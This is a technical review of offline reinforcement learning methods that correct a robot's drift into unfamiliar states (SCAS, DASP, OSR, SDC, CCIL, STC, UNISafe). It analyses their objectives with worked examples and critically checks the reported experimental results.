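Suppose that from nearly the same state, the log leads to $+1$ half the time and to $-1$ the other half, and never to 0. The agent might be passing a pillar on either side. SCAS minimises a weighted squared distance to the logged next states, and the single prediction that does this best is

$$x^* = \frac{\omega_+ \cdot 1 + \omega_- \cdot (-1)}{\omega_+ + \omega_-}.$$

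With equal weights the aim is 0, which is the pillar.

The value weights can move the aim away from the middle. SCAS sets $\omega = e^{\alpha(V(s')-V(s))}$, with a default $\alpha$ of 5 and a cap of 50 on each weight. If the current state has a value of 0.5, the results are:

| Value at $+1$ | Value at $-1$ | Weights | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 12.2 and 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.65 and 0.61 | 0.46 |
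| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 50 and 50 | 0 |

A clear difference in value between the outcomes practically solves the problem, but the problem remains if they tie, which is quite plausible here because both ways round a pillar may be equally good. In the last row, one outcome is clearly better, but the weights are still equal because both gains exceed 0.78, the point at which the cap takes effect.

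The weights also separate outcomes poorly when the goal is far away. In AntMaze, Mao and colleagues subtract 1 from every reward, so the robot loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal, and they use a discount factor of 0.99. Let $+1$ be one step nearer the goal and $-1$ one step further away. The aim falls from 0.95 at 100 steps from the goal to 0.24 at 300 steps, because discounting shrinks the difference in value between the two outcomes.

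Mao and colleagues note that next-state distributions often have several peaks, and their theory does not average them. They prove that with deterministic dynamics and no noise, the best policy chooses at random among the logged actions, with probabilities

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_\beta(a|s)\,e^{\alpha V(M(s,a))}.$$

In the first row of the table, this policy would go to $+1$ with probability 0.993 and otherwise to $-1$, but never to 0. The averaging comes from the implementation, which combines squared error with a policy that outputs a single action. The order of the distributions in the Kullback-Leibler divergence also matters. SCAS puts the target distribution first, which penalises missing either peak. Putting the model's distribution first would instead penalise predictions where the log has no data.

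SDC can also favor the average, depending on the width of its kernel. With a very narrow kernel, a policy that always reaches $+1$ has a squared discrepancy of 0.5, the same as the left-foot policy earlier, while a policy that always reaches the midpoint, 0, has 1.5. Once the kernel is wider than about 0.9, the midpoint policy has the lower discrepancy.

The experiments with $\alpha$ fit this account. At $\alpha = 0$ SCAS aims at plain averages, and Mao and colleagues found that a large $\alpha$ was crucial on all four AntMaze tasks. The best value was 5, and performance was worse at 10, probably because the objective became noisier. But the weights also steer the policy away from bad outcomes, which would help even if averaging did no harm, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. Averaging may often be harmless, because the possible next states after one short step usually lie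 close together, and their average lies near them.

### Accepting any familiar state

The ideal objective of DASP, short for Density-Aware Safety Perception, is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot|\hat{s},a)}\big[\log d_\beta(s')\big],$$

where $d_\beta$ is the density of the states that the behaviour policy visits. In the pillar example, $+1$ and $-1$ would both score well and 0 would score badly. The policy is also free to return to whichever dense region is easiest to reach.

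Since neither $T$ nor $d_\beta$ is known, *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* estimates them together, using DASP's two encoders and its decoder. Write $q_\theta(z|s,a)$ and $q_\psi(z|s')$ for the encoders, $z$ for the code and $\mu_\phi(z)$ for the decoder. Training on logged transitions minimises

$$L(s,a,s') = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\theta(z|s,a)}\|\mu_\phi(z)-s'\|^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}\big(q_\theta(z|s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)}_{\text{prior}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}\big(q_\psi(z|s')\,\|\,q_\theta(z|s,a)\big)}_{\text{matching}}.$$

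The paper derives this loss from a lower bound on the average log-density of the next state, so a low loss suggests a high density. With $\hat{s}'$ for the predicted next state, the score at a perturbed state is

$$R(\hat{s},a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}'}\big[f_\tau\big(-L(\hat{s},a,\hat{s}')\big)\big],$$

where $f_\tau$ is the clipping function. The policy maximises $Q(s,a)$ at logged states plus a multiple of $R$ at perturbed ones. The published formula has no minus sign in front of $L$. But the paper reports values of $e^R$ below 1, which would be impossible if $R$ were the loss itself, since none of its terms can be negative.

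The score is only an indirect test of whether the predicted state is familiar. The reconstruction term is weak evidence. The prior term depends only on the state and action, and it is lowest when their code carries no information about them. Only the matching term encodes the predicted state, and it measures whether that code agrees with the code used to make the prediction. An unfamiliar state-action pair could therefore pass if the encoder represents it like an ordinary one. Still, the prior and matching terms may catch some unfamiliar pairs, and SCAS has no comparable check.

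Without a fixed target, DASP may tolerate larger noise. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* used noise between 0.001 and 0.01 on the standard benchmarks. For tests with outside pushes, the researchers raised it from 0.001 to 0.05 on HalfCheetah and from 0.01 to 0.07 on Walker2d, but kept it at 0.005 on Hopper. They acknowledge that DASP cannot help very far from the data. If every available action leads somewhere unfamiliar, the score no longer separates them, and the guidance amounts to a random walk.

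### Why maximising favours flattering errors

Let action $i$ have a true score $t_i$ and a predicted score $t_i + e_i$, where the errors average zero for each action. The policy picks the action $i^*$ with the highest predicted score. That score is at least as high as the predicted score of the truly best action, so

$$\mathbb{E}[t_{i^*} + e_{i^*}] \;\ge\; \max_i t_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[t_{i^*}], \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mathbb{E}[e_{i^*}] \ge 0.$$

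The model can be unbiased for every single action and still tend to overrate the one the policy chooses.

The effect is largest where the model's errors vary most, usually among unfamiliar actions. Suppose one familiar action has a true score of 1, which the model predicts exactly, and nine unfamiliar actions have true scores of 0. If the model's errors on those nine are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one of them has a higher predicted score than the familiar action. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance falls to 0.4 per cent.

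SDC and SCAS also favor actions that prediction errors make look better than they are, but the error has to move the prediction close to a particular target. DASP accepts any dense region, which makes its targets easier to reach but also makes it more likely that a prediction lands in one only because of an error. For example, suppose an action really leads to 3, and the prediction has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that the prediction lands within 0.1 of a target at 0 is about 0.0009, while the chance that it lands in a dense region between −1 and 1 is 0.023, about 25 times as high.

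In practice the selection should be weaker than these examples suggest. Clipping removes the incentive to find the most favourable prediction, though a bad action can still pass the threshold. Training also moves the policy in small steps instead of searching through every action. And because a single network chooses the actions for all states, it mainly exploits errors that recur across neighbouring states. Some errors do recur, as when a model regularly predicts normal strides in place of stumbles. Chen and colleagues likewise found world models that misread novel states.

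DASP checks its score by comparing the learned model with the true dynamics only at logged states, using random actions and actions from a trained policy. This does not test for the selection, because the policy did not choose any of those actions to maximise the score at a perturbed state. In related work, *Beyond Penalization* (2026) found that if the model is undertrained, judging unfamiliar actions by their predicted next states can be worse than not judging them at all.

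### Random outcomes

According to the DASP paper, SCAS's reliance on an accurate model is a particular disadvantage when the dynamics are random. The criticism is sound. SCAS's forward model makes a single prediction and trains on squared error, so at best it predicts the average outcome. For a target $g$, the true expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\|s' - g\|^2 = \big\|\mathbb{E}[s'] - g\big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big\|s' - \mathbb{E}[s']\big\|^2,$$

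and SCAS's penalty includes only the first term on the right. Suppose the target is 0 and one action leads to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, while another always leads to 0.1. The true expected squared distances are 1 and 0.01. SCAS computes 0 and 0.01, so it prefers the gamble.

DASP may have the same problem. In its derivation, the decoder reconstructs the next state from a code based on that next state, so the code could record which next state occurred. But the published training loss draws the code from $q_\theta(z|s,a)$, which depends only on the state and action, so the code cannot record this. The decoder then minimizes squared error by outputting the average next state for every code. If the implementation follows the published loss, DASP scores the density of this average next state.

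Such a score can lead DASP to reject a harmless action if $+1$ and $-1$ are both familiar states and 0 is not. DASP would also approve a step on loose gravel that tips the robot far to the left or far to the right, because the average of the two outcomes is an upright posture. An implementation that followed the derivation could sample both falls and score each one, although it would still have to extrapolate the probabilities to a perturbed state. SDC's forward model predicts a spread, but each of its Gaussians would put most of the probability between the two falls. The simulated running robots have deterministic dynamics, so results on those benchmarks cannot show which method handles random outcomes best.

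## What experiments show about model quality and recovery

Nobody seems to have directly measured how much model error hurts recovery. An experiment would need to move the agent a known distance from the data, measure the dynamics model's error there, and record whether the agent gets back. Some published experiments vary the model but leave the agent undisturbed, and others disturb the agent without checking the model's accuracy. Model error should not be hard to measure in a simulator, where researchers can load any state, apply the policy's action and compare the result with the model's prediction. Lu and colleagues did this for imagined trajectories but did not study recovery.

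### Varying the model

Mao and colleagues varied the quality of SCAS's forward model by saving copies of it during training, from about 10 training steps to about 100,000. They ran SCAS with each copy on medium and medium-expert data for Hopper and Walker2d. A model trained for only ten steps has learned almost nothing, so the correction term pushes the policy in nearly arbitrary directions, and a poor return is unsurprising.

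The design gives limited evidence about recovery because SCAS uses the same term both for recovery and to suppress unfamiliar actions. When Mao and colleagues removed the term, the estimated values diverged early in training. A bad model can therefore ruin the policy before it has to recover from anything, and the test runs included no perturbations. Mao and colleagues also measured accuracy by the model's training loss, its error on logged transitions. Two copies with nearly the same loss could still differ a lot at perturbed states, or in how their predictions change with the action.

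The earlier finding that an undertrained model can be worse than none comes from DOSER, a method introduced in *Beyond Penalization* that classifies unfamiliar actions but does not correct states. DOSER adds noise to an action and uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to restore it. A large restoration error marks the action as unfamiliar. A forward model then predicts the state the action would lead to. DOSER raises the action's value if that state looks familiar and has at least as high an estimated value as the state predicted for the best familiar action. Otherwise, DOSER lowers the action's value. The harm appeared on one dataset, presumably because wrong predictions put actions in the wrong category.

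Even a properly trained model added little. Across nine datasets for the running robots, DOSER averaged 93.2, against 91.6 for a version that penalised all unfamiliar actions equally and needed no dynamics model. The largest gain on any dataset was 4.2 points. Another version used the model to spare some actions from the penalty but gave no bonus to promising ones, and it did slightly worse than the version without a model on three of the nine datasets. Because the gain from good predictions is so small, even a moderately inaccurate model can make the results worse than using no model.

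*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports these average density scores at logged states, using either the real next state or the one that DASP's learned model predicts:

| Robot | Trained policy's actions, true / learned | Random actions, true / learned |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.37 / 0.38 |
| Hopper | 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.21 / 0.19 |
| Walker2d | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.27 |

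The averages are close, though the learned model exaggerated the difference between good and random actions on all three robots, from 0.12 to 0.17 on Walker2d. Averages can also agree when individual predictions are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A more informative experiment would train the policy once with the learned model and once with the simulator in its place, then compare how well the two policies recover. The difference would measure the effect of model error on recovery.

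The same paper varied the amount of medium data from 200,000 to 800,000 transitions. DASP's lead over OSR-10, a version of OSR with ten Q-functions, grew as the dataset got larger. This is consistent with a forward model needing more data than an inverse model, but the value estimates and the policy also change with the amount of data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

### Scores without a disturbance

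On the standard benchmarks, correction methods generally beat conservative Q-learning (CQL). The DASP paper gives these average scores:

| Method | Running robots, 15 datasets | AntMaze, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 67.4 | 36.3 |
| SDC | 70.2 | 48.2 |
| SCAS | 76.3 | 68.5 |
| OSR-10 | 86.2 | 64.3 |
| DASP | 89.0 | 68.6 |

Much of the difference in scores between methods probably has little to do with correction. Plain OSR, with two Q-functions, averaged 76.7 on the running robots, about 9.5 points below OSR-10. RORL, which smooths the policy and the value estimates around logged states, averaged 85.7 without a dynamics model. SCAS used one set of hyperparameters for every dataset, while several competitors used hyperparameters tuned to the task.

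Adding a correction term to an existing algorithm allows a fairer comparison. Mao and colleagues tested the SCAS term in three algorithms on nine datasets. It raised the average score by 8.6 points for CQL, 4.2 for implicit Q-learning (IQL) and 1.8 for TD3+BC, which adds an imitation penalty to a standard algorithm. More than half of the gain for CQL came from one dataset, Hopper-medium, where the score rose from 53.0 to 96.1.

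These gains don't necessarily come from recovery, because the correction term has several effects. SCAS still performed well on most AntMaze tasks when Mao and colleagues removed the ordinary value term from the policy's objective and left only the correction. The correction favors high-value next states, which was apparently enough to improve the policy.

SCAS also performed reasonably well on NeoRL, a benchmark with narrow datasets collected by more cautious policies. Its total over nine datasets was 548.7, almost the same as the 546.5 of MOBILE, a model-based method that was tuned for each dataset. MOPO, which trains on imagined trajectories and penalises uncertain predictions, scored 256.5. But MOBILE beat SCAS on all three HalfCheetah datasets, so a one-step correction was not always the better use of a model.

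### Knocking the robot off course

Jiang and colleagues tested recovery more directly. They trained policies on medium-expert data and disturbed the robots with 5, 10 or 20 steps of random actions, which they called slight, moderate and large disturbances. The table gives the scores after a large disturbance, with the percentage drop from the undisturbed score in brackets:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
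|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42.1 (32.5) | 54.4 (51.0) | 52.0 (47.3) |
| SDC | 83.3 (17.8) | 89.2 (21.0) | 95.6 (9.2) |
| OSR | 91.7 (3.2) | 106.1 (6.2) | 110.1 (3.7) |
| OSR-v | 79.8 (19.5) | 105.6 (6.7) | 106.7 (5.5) |

After slight and moderate disturbances, none of the three correction methods lost more than about 3.5 per cent of its score, while CQL lost up to 22 per cent. The published percentages match the drops recomputed from the scores to about a tenth of a point, with two exceptions. For CQL on Walker2d after a slight disturbance, the paper prints a drop of 47.3 per cent, but a fall from 98.7 to 81.1 is 17.8 per cent. The printed figure matches the one for the large disturbance, so this is presumably a copying error. For SDC on Hopper, the slight drop should be 0.8 per cent instead of 0.6.

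Under the large disturbance on HalfCheetah, OSR-v loses more performance than OSR, although both use an inverse model. OSR-v works through the value estimates, so bad values at unfamiliar states could explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Jiang and colleagues do not report how far these disturbances pushed the robots from the data, and the distance is hard to infer. They describe the random actions as Gaussian noise with a magnitude of 0.001, while the robots accept actions between −1 and 1. If the noise replaced the policy's actions, the motors were practically off and the robot coasted, which is a different test from a shove that suddenly changes its velocity. If the noise was added to the policy's actions, it seems far too small to explain CQL's losses. A "large" disturbance also differs a lot between robots, because twenty steps last a full second for HalfCheetah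 but only 0.16 seconds for Hopper and Walker2d.

Some of the undisturbed scores for the competing methods come from earlier papers. If Jiang and colleagues trained new policies for the disturbance tests, part of a drop in score may come from the difference between two training runs rather than from the disturbance.

Jiang and colleagues compared OSR with RORL in their supplement. On HalfCheetah, RORL scored 103.8 and OSR 94.1 after a slight disturbance, but after a large one RORL scored 55.6 and OSR 91.7. The results for the other two robots follow the same pattern, though their names appear to be swapped in the table.

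Another test in the supplement suggests that much of the robustness in that comparison may come from the training noise rather than from correction. In this test, the researchers altered what the robots observed instead of moving them. Averaged over nine settings, RORL scored 60.2 and OSR-10 scored 64.0. Retraining both with larger noise raised the scores to 68.7 and 72.1. The extra noise added about 8 points to each method, roughly twice the difference between them. The disturbance tests also lack the most important control here, CQL combined with imitation on noisy states, so they cannot show how much the inverse model contributed.

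In the supplement, Walker2d fails to recover under OSR after 100 steps (0.8 seconds) of random actions. Mao and colleagues also tested SCAS by disturbing its actions, so it is again unclear how far the robot moved.

The DASP paper repeated the disturbance tests with policies trained on medium data. These are the scores after a large disturbance, with drops computed from the paper's undisturbed scores:

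| Robot | RORL | SDC | OSR-10 | DASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 35.4 (47.0) | 34.0 (27.8) | 50.8 (24.3) | 54.6 (22.4) |
| Hopper | 82.1 (21.7) | 75.5 (17.3) | 94.7 (10.2) | 89.5 (17.6) |
| Walker2d | 71.8 (29.9) | 65.3 (19.5) | 88.6 (13.1) | 89.1 (18.0) |

DASP scored higher than OSR-10 in seven of the nine combinations of robot and disturbance, usually by about a point or less, but it lost a larger percentage of its undisturbed score in eight. DASP's freedom to return to any dense region gave it no clear advantage in recovery over OSR-10, which learns from particular logged next states.

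The paper reports smaller drops for DASP, such as 14.4 per cent on Walker2d instead of 18.0. A 14.4 per cent drop implies an undisturbed score of 104.1, but the paper gives 108.6 elsewhere. The researchers raised the training noise on HalfCheetah and Walker2d for these tests, which may have lowered the undisturbed scores. That can't fully explain the discrepancy, because the Hopper figures also disagree and the noise there stayed the same. Even by the paper's smaller figures, DASP's score dropped more than OSR-10's in seven of the nine cases.

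Mao and colleagues' paper on SCAS and the papers on OSR and DASP also use pictures of the states that agents visited. The SCAS and OSR pictures were made with t-SNE, a technique that reduces many variables to a two-dimensional map. In these maps, the corrected agents' states mostly overlap with the data, which is reasonable evidence that those agents stayed in familiar regions. The maps give little evidence of how far the other agents strayed, because t-SNE does not preserve distances.

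### Starting outside the data

Some experiments start the agent in an unfamiliar state. In the small square world of Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022), the test runs started at most 0.1 units above the highest training start, or 5 per cent of the square's 2-unit width. Logged trajectories that started lower may have passed through the same strip, in which case the training data would already have covered the states where the test runs started.

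Jiang and colleagues generated more varied starting states with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces states and another tries to tell them from logged ones. They recorded both the normalised score and the share of runs in which the robot recovered:

| Robot | CQL score | CQL recovery | OSR score | OSR recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20.4 | 33.8% | 40.1 | 69.9% |
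| Hopper | 36.5 | 39.1% | 72.0 | 88.8% |
| Walker2d | 13.1 | 12.6% | 43.3 | 32.4% |

OSR recovered at least twice as often as CQL on every robot, but it still failed about two-thirds of the time on Walker2d. In the disturbance tests, OSR lost less than 4 per cent of its Walker2d score. The generated states were probably much harder to recover from than the random actions, which may have been a mild test.

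The supplement doesn't define recovery or report how far the generated states were from the data. Jiang and colleagues wanted to generate states where the behaviour policy is most uncertain about which action to take, but the published objective minimises that uncertainty. If the code did the same, the generator would have tended to produce states where the behaviour policy was confident.

Distance is easiest to work out in Mao and colleagues' maze with the missing quarter, an open room measuring 3 by 5 units. The deleted corner, where the test runs started at random, measured 1.5 by 2.5. Two sides of the corner are walls, so the nearest data lie across the other two. If the starts were uniform, the average distance to the edge of the data was 0.6 units and the greatest was 1.5. The results, over five random seeds, were:

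| Method | Steps to leave the corner | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 84.7 ± 44.7 | 38.5 ± 25.4 |
| CQL | 63.8 ± 33.0 | 41.2 ± 42.0 |
| TD3+BC | 58.0 ± 35.7 | 63.9 ± 39.3 |
| MOPO | 50.6 ± 25.4 | 110.1 ± 78.8 |
| IQL | 37.7 ± 6.7 | 335.0 ± 114.9 |
| SCAS | 22.8 ± 3.1 | 571.9 ± 2.7 |

SCAS left the corner fastest and was by far the most consistent. But its training noise was far too small to reach into the corner, so the result is almost no evidence of how accurate the forward model was there. The model could have been badly wrong in the middle of the corner without affecting the policy.

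The goal, at (2, 3), also lies outside the deleted corner, so an agent that heads for the goal will leave the corner anyway. IQL has no correction term or dynamics model, yet it left faster than MOPO, which has a dynamics model. SCAS favours high-value next states, so its advantage may come partly from pursuing the goal. Putting the goal inside the corner would separate pursuing the goal from returning to the data, because an agent that returned to the data would then be moving away from its reward.

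### Reruns and dataset versions

Reported scores for SDC differ between papers. On Hopper-medium, Jiang and colleagues report 91.3, while Mao and colleagues got 64.7 with their own implementation, even though they used the published SDC settings and tried five weights for the conservative penalty on each dataset. On AntMaze, SDC averages 61.2 in Jiang and colleagues' table and 48.2 in the DASP paper's.

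Different dataset versions may explain some of this. Jiang and colleagues used version 0 of AntMaze, while Mao and colleagues used version 2 and reran OSR from its official code, so the two sets of OSR scores on AntMaze could both be correct even though they differ. The AntMaze scores listed for OSR-10 in the DASP paper match those Jiang and colleagues published for plain OSR, so they are probably scores for the plain version.

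Jiang and colleagues label their results for the running robots version 2, but some of their figures for competing methods look older. They report CQL scores of 26.7 on Walker2d's medium-replay data and 48.6 on Hopper's, whereas Mao and colleagues report 81.8 and 88.7. The SDC scores on these two datasets, 30.3 and 48.2, are close to the lower CQL figures. OSR scored 87.9 and 96.7.

These two datasets account for OSR's entire lead over SDC on the running robots. Over all fifteen datasets, OSR averages 76.7 and SDC 70.2, but without the two medium-replay datasets the averages are 74.4 for OSR and 75.0 for SDC. If the SDC figures do come from older data, the standard scores are no reason to prefer an inverse model to a forward one. The DASP paper uses the same SDC figures, so its comparison has the same problem.

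## Filtering recovery targets by model uncertainty

A dynamics model usually predicts some corrections more accurately than others, so a method could try to learn only from those the model probably predicts correctly. SDC, SCAS and OSR instead train on every correction their models produce, although SDC already has an ensemble. The more developed filters come from related problems: imitation learning, adapting a policy to changed physics, and keeping robots away from failures.

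### Keep, down-weight or reject

A filter works in three steps:

1. Propose a correction, such as an action at a perturbed state together with the next state that the model predicts.
2. Estimate how reliable the model is for that state and action, for example from ensemble disagreement.
3. Keep the correction, give it less weight in training, or reject it.

As an illustration, take the earlier system with one state variable, where the data cover states from 0.8 to 1.2, the target is 1, and a disturbance has pushed the state to 2. Five models each predict the next state for three candidate actions:

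| Candidate | Five predictions | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | 1.48, 1.49, 1.50, 1.51, 1.52 | 1.50 | 0.014 |
| Medium push | 1.14, 1.17, 1.20, 1.23, 1.26 | 1.20 | 0.042 |
| Strong push | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.283 |

The strong push is perfect if judged by the mean alone. A filter with a standard deviation threshold of 0.1 rejects it, leaving the medium push as the best candidate. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 leaves only the gentle push, and lowering it to 0.01 leaves no candidates, so the policy gets no guidance at this state.

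Down-weighting uncertain targets avoids the sharp cutoff. A weight of $e^{-u/0.1}$, where $u$ is the standard deviation, gives 0.87 for the gentle push, 0.65 for the medium push and 0.06 for the strong push. Another option is to add a penalty $\lambda u$ to the distance between the mean and the target. The strong push then has the lowest total if $\lambda$ is below about 0.8, the medium push if $\lambda$ is between 0.8 and about 10.6, and the gentle push if $\lambda$ is higher. A large enough penalty therefore favours whichever action moves the system least.

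A method can also use the disagreement without a threshold. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) keeps the few ensemble models that predict the lowest value for a given state and action, and gives the most weight to the one with the lowest prediction. The most cautious version of this idea would judge each push by its worst prediction. This also selects the medium push, whose worst prediction misses the target by 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the strong push and 0.52 for the gentle one.

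### Staying close to the demonstrations

*CCIL* filters by distance instead of disagreement. It starts from expert demonstrations, adds synthetic corrective examples, and trains a policy on both by behaviour cloning. One version takes an expert transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ and adds a little noise $\Delta$ to the action. It then searches for a starting state $x$ from which the learned model predicts that the noisy action leads to $s'$:

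$$M(x, a+\Delta) = s'.$$

The method adds the pair $(x, a+\Delta)$ to the training data if $x$ lies within 0.01 of $s$, and discards it otherwise. According to the model, the action in each kept pair fits the starting state, unlike in OSR's copied labels.

The paper proves a bound on the error of such a label. Write the true dynamics as $T(s,a) = s + f(s,a)$, where $f$ is the change of state in one step. Assume that near the expert data, $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K_S$ with respect to the state and $K_A$ with respect to the action. If the search succeeds exactly and the dynamics are deterministic, the model's prediction at the label equals $s'$, which is also the true outcome $T(s,a)$ of the expert's step. The model error at the label is therefore

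$$\|T(x,a+\Delta) - M(x,a+\Delta)\| = \|T(x,a+\Delta) - T(s,a)\|.$$

The model has dropped out of the right-hand side. Writing out $T$ and applying the two constants gives

$$\|x - s + f(x,a+\Delta) - f(s,a)\| \le (1+K_S)\,\|x-s\| + K_A\|\Delta\|.$$

If the search leaves a small residual, its size goes on top.

This bound doesn't depend on the model's accuracy or smoothness, so it holds even for a poor model, as long as the proposed state lies close to $s$. The same calculation covers a method that uses no model and copies the expert's action to a random state at the same distance. The theorem is therefore no evidence that solving for $x$ is better than copying. It also doesn't guarantee a recovery, since an agent that starts 0.01 from the expert's state may end up $(1+K_S)$ times as far from the expert's next state.

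A second version of the method keeps the expert's action and searches for a state $x$ that leads to $s$ itself. Its bound has the same form as the earlier one-step bound, $e + (K+K')d$, so the model's accuracy and smoothness do matter in this version. The distance from $x$ to $s$ is the size of the movement that the model predicts for one step, so a filter that limits this distance to 0.01 discards labels wherever the system moves fast.

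A check of the theory used a pendulum with known dynamics. The labelled actions missed their targets by 0.024 on average, against a bound of 0.065 calculated from a Lipschitz constant of 12 and a distance of 0.005. But the constant looks too large. Twelve is about right for the pendulum's continuous rate of change, whereas the model predicts the change over 0.02 seconds, for which the constant should be nearer 0.24. The bound would then be about 0.006, a quarter of the measured error. The error may exceed this smaller bound because the check leaves out the residual of the approximate search, which the theorem includes.

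The comparison with noisy behaviour cloning, which uses copied actions, is more informative. On eight simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks with noisy sensors and motors, *CCIL* scored higher on five and lower on three. On Walker2d, for example, its average return was 3,538, compared with 2,893 for noisy behaviour cloning and 1,923 for plain behaviour cloning. Results often varied widely between runs. Training the model to be smooth also seemed to help, since labels from an ordinary model improved only slightly on behaviour cloning in the pendulum task. *CCIL* used the same rejection limit throughout without tuning it, and no experiment isolates the limit's effect.

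### Checking one model against another

A filter can also compare a proposed correction with the original data. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (Yan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a policy for an altered robot, with half the gravity, half the friction or differently sized limbs. The source dataset is large and comes from the standard D4RL robots, while the target dataset has only about 5,000 transitions from the altered version.

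A source transition from $s$ to $s'$ may be possible for the altered robot too, but with a different action. The method, called STC, trains an inverse model on the target data and uses it to replace the source action $a$ with a new action $\hat{a}$. It adjusts the reward to match, using the slope of a learned reward model. A forward model $M$, trained on the same target data, then compares the two actions:

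$$\varepsilon_{\text{orig}} = \|M(s,a) - s'\|^2, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{corr}} = \|M(s,\hat{a}) - s'\|^2.$$

STC accepts the correction if $\varepsilon_{\text{corr}} < \lambda\,\varepsilon_{\text{orig}}$. Otherwise, it keeps the original transition, so the dataset stays the same size but may retain an action that doesn't suit the altered robot.

The researchers first tried correcting every transition. This improved performance in some environments but degraded it significantly in others. They attribute the degradation to an inverse model that is unreliable away from its small dataset. They give no figures for this trial, but among these designs it is the most direct report of what happens without a filter.

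The filter is looser at the settings Yan and colleagues used than their description suggests. They describe it as accepting a correction only when it fits the target dynamics substantially better than the original, but they set $\lambda$ to 1 or 5, depending on the task. Any improvement is enough at $\lambda = 1$, and at $\lambda = 5$ a correction can pass even if its discrepancy is four times as large as the original's. They report that the method performed poorly with correction turned off and that the best threshold varied between tasks.

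With these settings, STC averaged 43.6 over 24 combinations of robot, altered physics and source data. The best competing method, which filters the source data without correcting it, averaged 34.1, and implicit Q-learning on the combined datasets averaged 28.2. STC scored highest on 18 of the 24 combinations. Part of its lead may come from its different policy objective and from tuning two settings for each environment. STC's average on four tasks rose from 46.2 to 59.1 when it had 100,000 target transitions instead of 5,000, though the policy also trained on the extra data.

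The two models are trained on the same dataset, so they can make matching errors. In the earlier example, the true system is $s' = s + a$, but every logged action is $a = -0.5s$. An inverse model $a = -s'$ and a forward model $s' = -a$ both fit that log perfectly. Given a source transition from 2 to 3, the inverse model proposes an action of −3, the forward model predicts a next state of 3, and the discrepancy is zero. In the real system, that action would lead from 2 to −1, while the correct action, 1, would get a discrepancy of 16. Real datasets are rarely this uniform, but a low discrepancy still shows only that the two models are consistent with each other.

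A forward model could check OSR's labels in much the same way. It would predict the next state from each perturbed state and copied action, and the method could drop the label if the prediction was too far from the logged next state. This check would require the forward model that OSR was designed to avoid, though only for filtering.

### Penalising uncertainty

Offline methods that train on imagined trajectories have used ensemble disagreement since 2020. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward, while MOReL uses disagreement to keep the policy where the models agree. Both guard against model exploitation, but neither trains recovery separately.

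RWM-O, from Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, applies MOPO's idea to real robots. Its model has five output networks, which predict the next observation from a shared recurrent network. The variance of their mean predictions is the uncertainty $u$, and the policy trains on the reward

$$\tilde{r} = r - \lambda u.$$

The researchers varied $\lambda$ on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the model but failed on the real dynamics, where the robot collided with things or couldn't walk at all. With $\lambda$ at 2 or above, the robot mostly stood still or made small, ineffective movements. A value of 1 worked well, but the useful range was narrow, and choosing $\lambda$ required testing the policies outside the model, which a strictly offline method cannot do during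 training.

Li and colleagues also trained a walking policy without a physics simulator, using about an hour of data from the physical robot (some 180,000 transitions), and ran it on the hardware. This is a considerable practical achievement, but it did not test recovery. All the data came from an expert policy that never fell or collided with anything, so the researchers say the model had to generalise only within a narrow range.

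### Treating uncertainty as a place to avoid

A penalty on uncertainty still lets the policy accept high uncertainty if the reward is large enough. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) treats high uncertainty itself as a failure. Its system, UNISafe, monitors the actions of any existing policy and overrides those that would lead to a labelled failure or to a region where the model's predictions are unreliable.

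UNISafe works from camera images, which a world model compresses into an internal state $z$. A separate ensemble of $n$ networks predicts the next internal state, and each network outputs a Gaussian distribution $p_i$. The uncertainty is

$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i\right) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i),$$

where $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If a robot steps on loose gravel and every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. If each network is confident but they predict different outcomes, $u$ is large. The measure is meant to capture only epistemic uncertainty.

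The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical procedure for choosing cutoffs from held-out data. For the task of pulling a block from a stack, the researchers set aside 100 trajectories. For each one, they found the uncertainty value that 95 per cent of its steps stayed below. They took the 96th smallest of these 100 values as the threshold. If a new trajectory comes from the same distribution, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that at least 95 per cent of its steps fall below the threshold.

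This guarantee covers only false alarms on familiar data and doesn't ensure that unfamiliar states will exceed the threshold. Random uncertainty scores would also satisfy it, so experiments are needed to show whether the filter detects bad predictions.

Once it has a threshold, UNISafe evaluates the future trajectory rather than only single predictions. It trains a value function that estimates the trajectory's worst point under the best available actions, counting uncertainty above the threshold as negative. The filter intervenes when the next state's value is too low, which may be well before the robot reaches the uncertain region.

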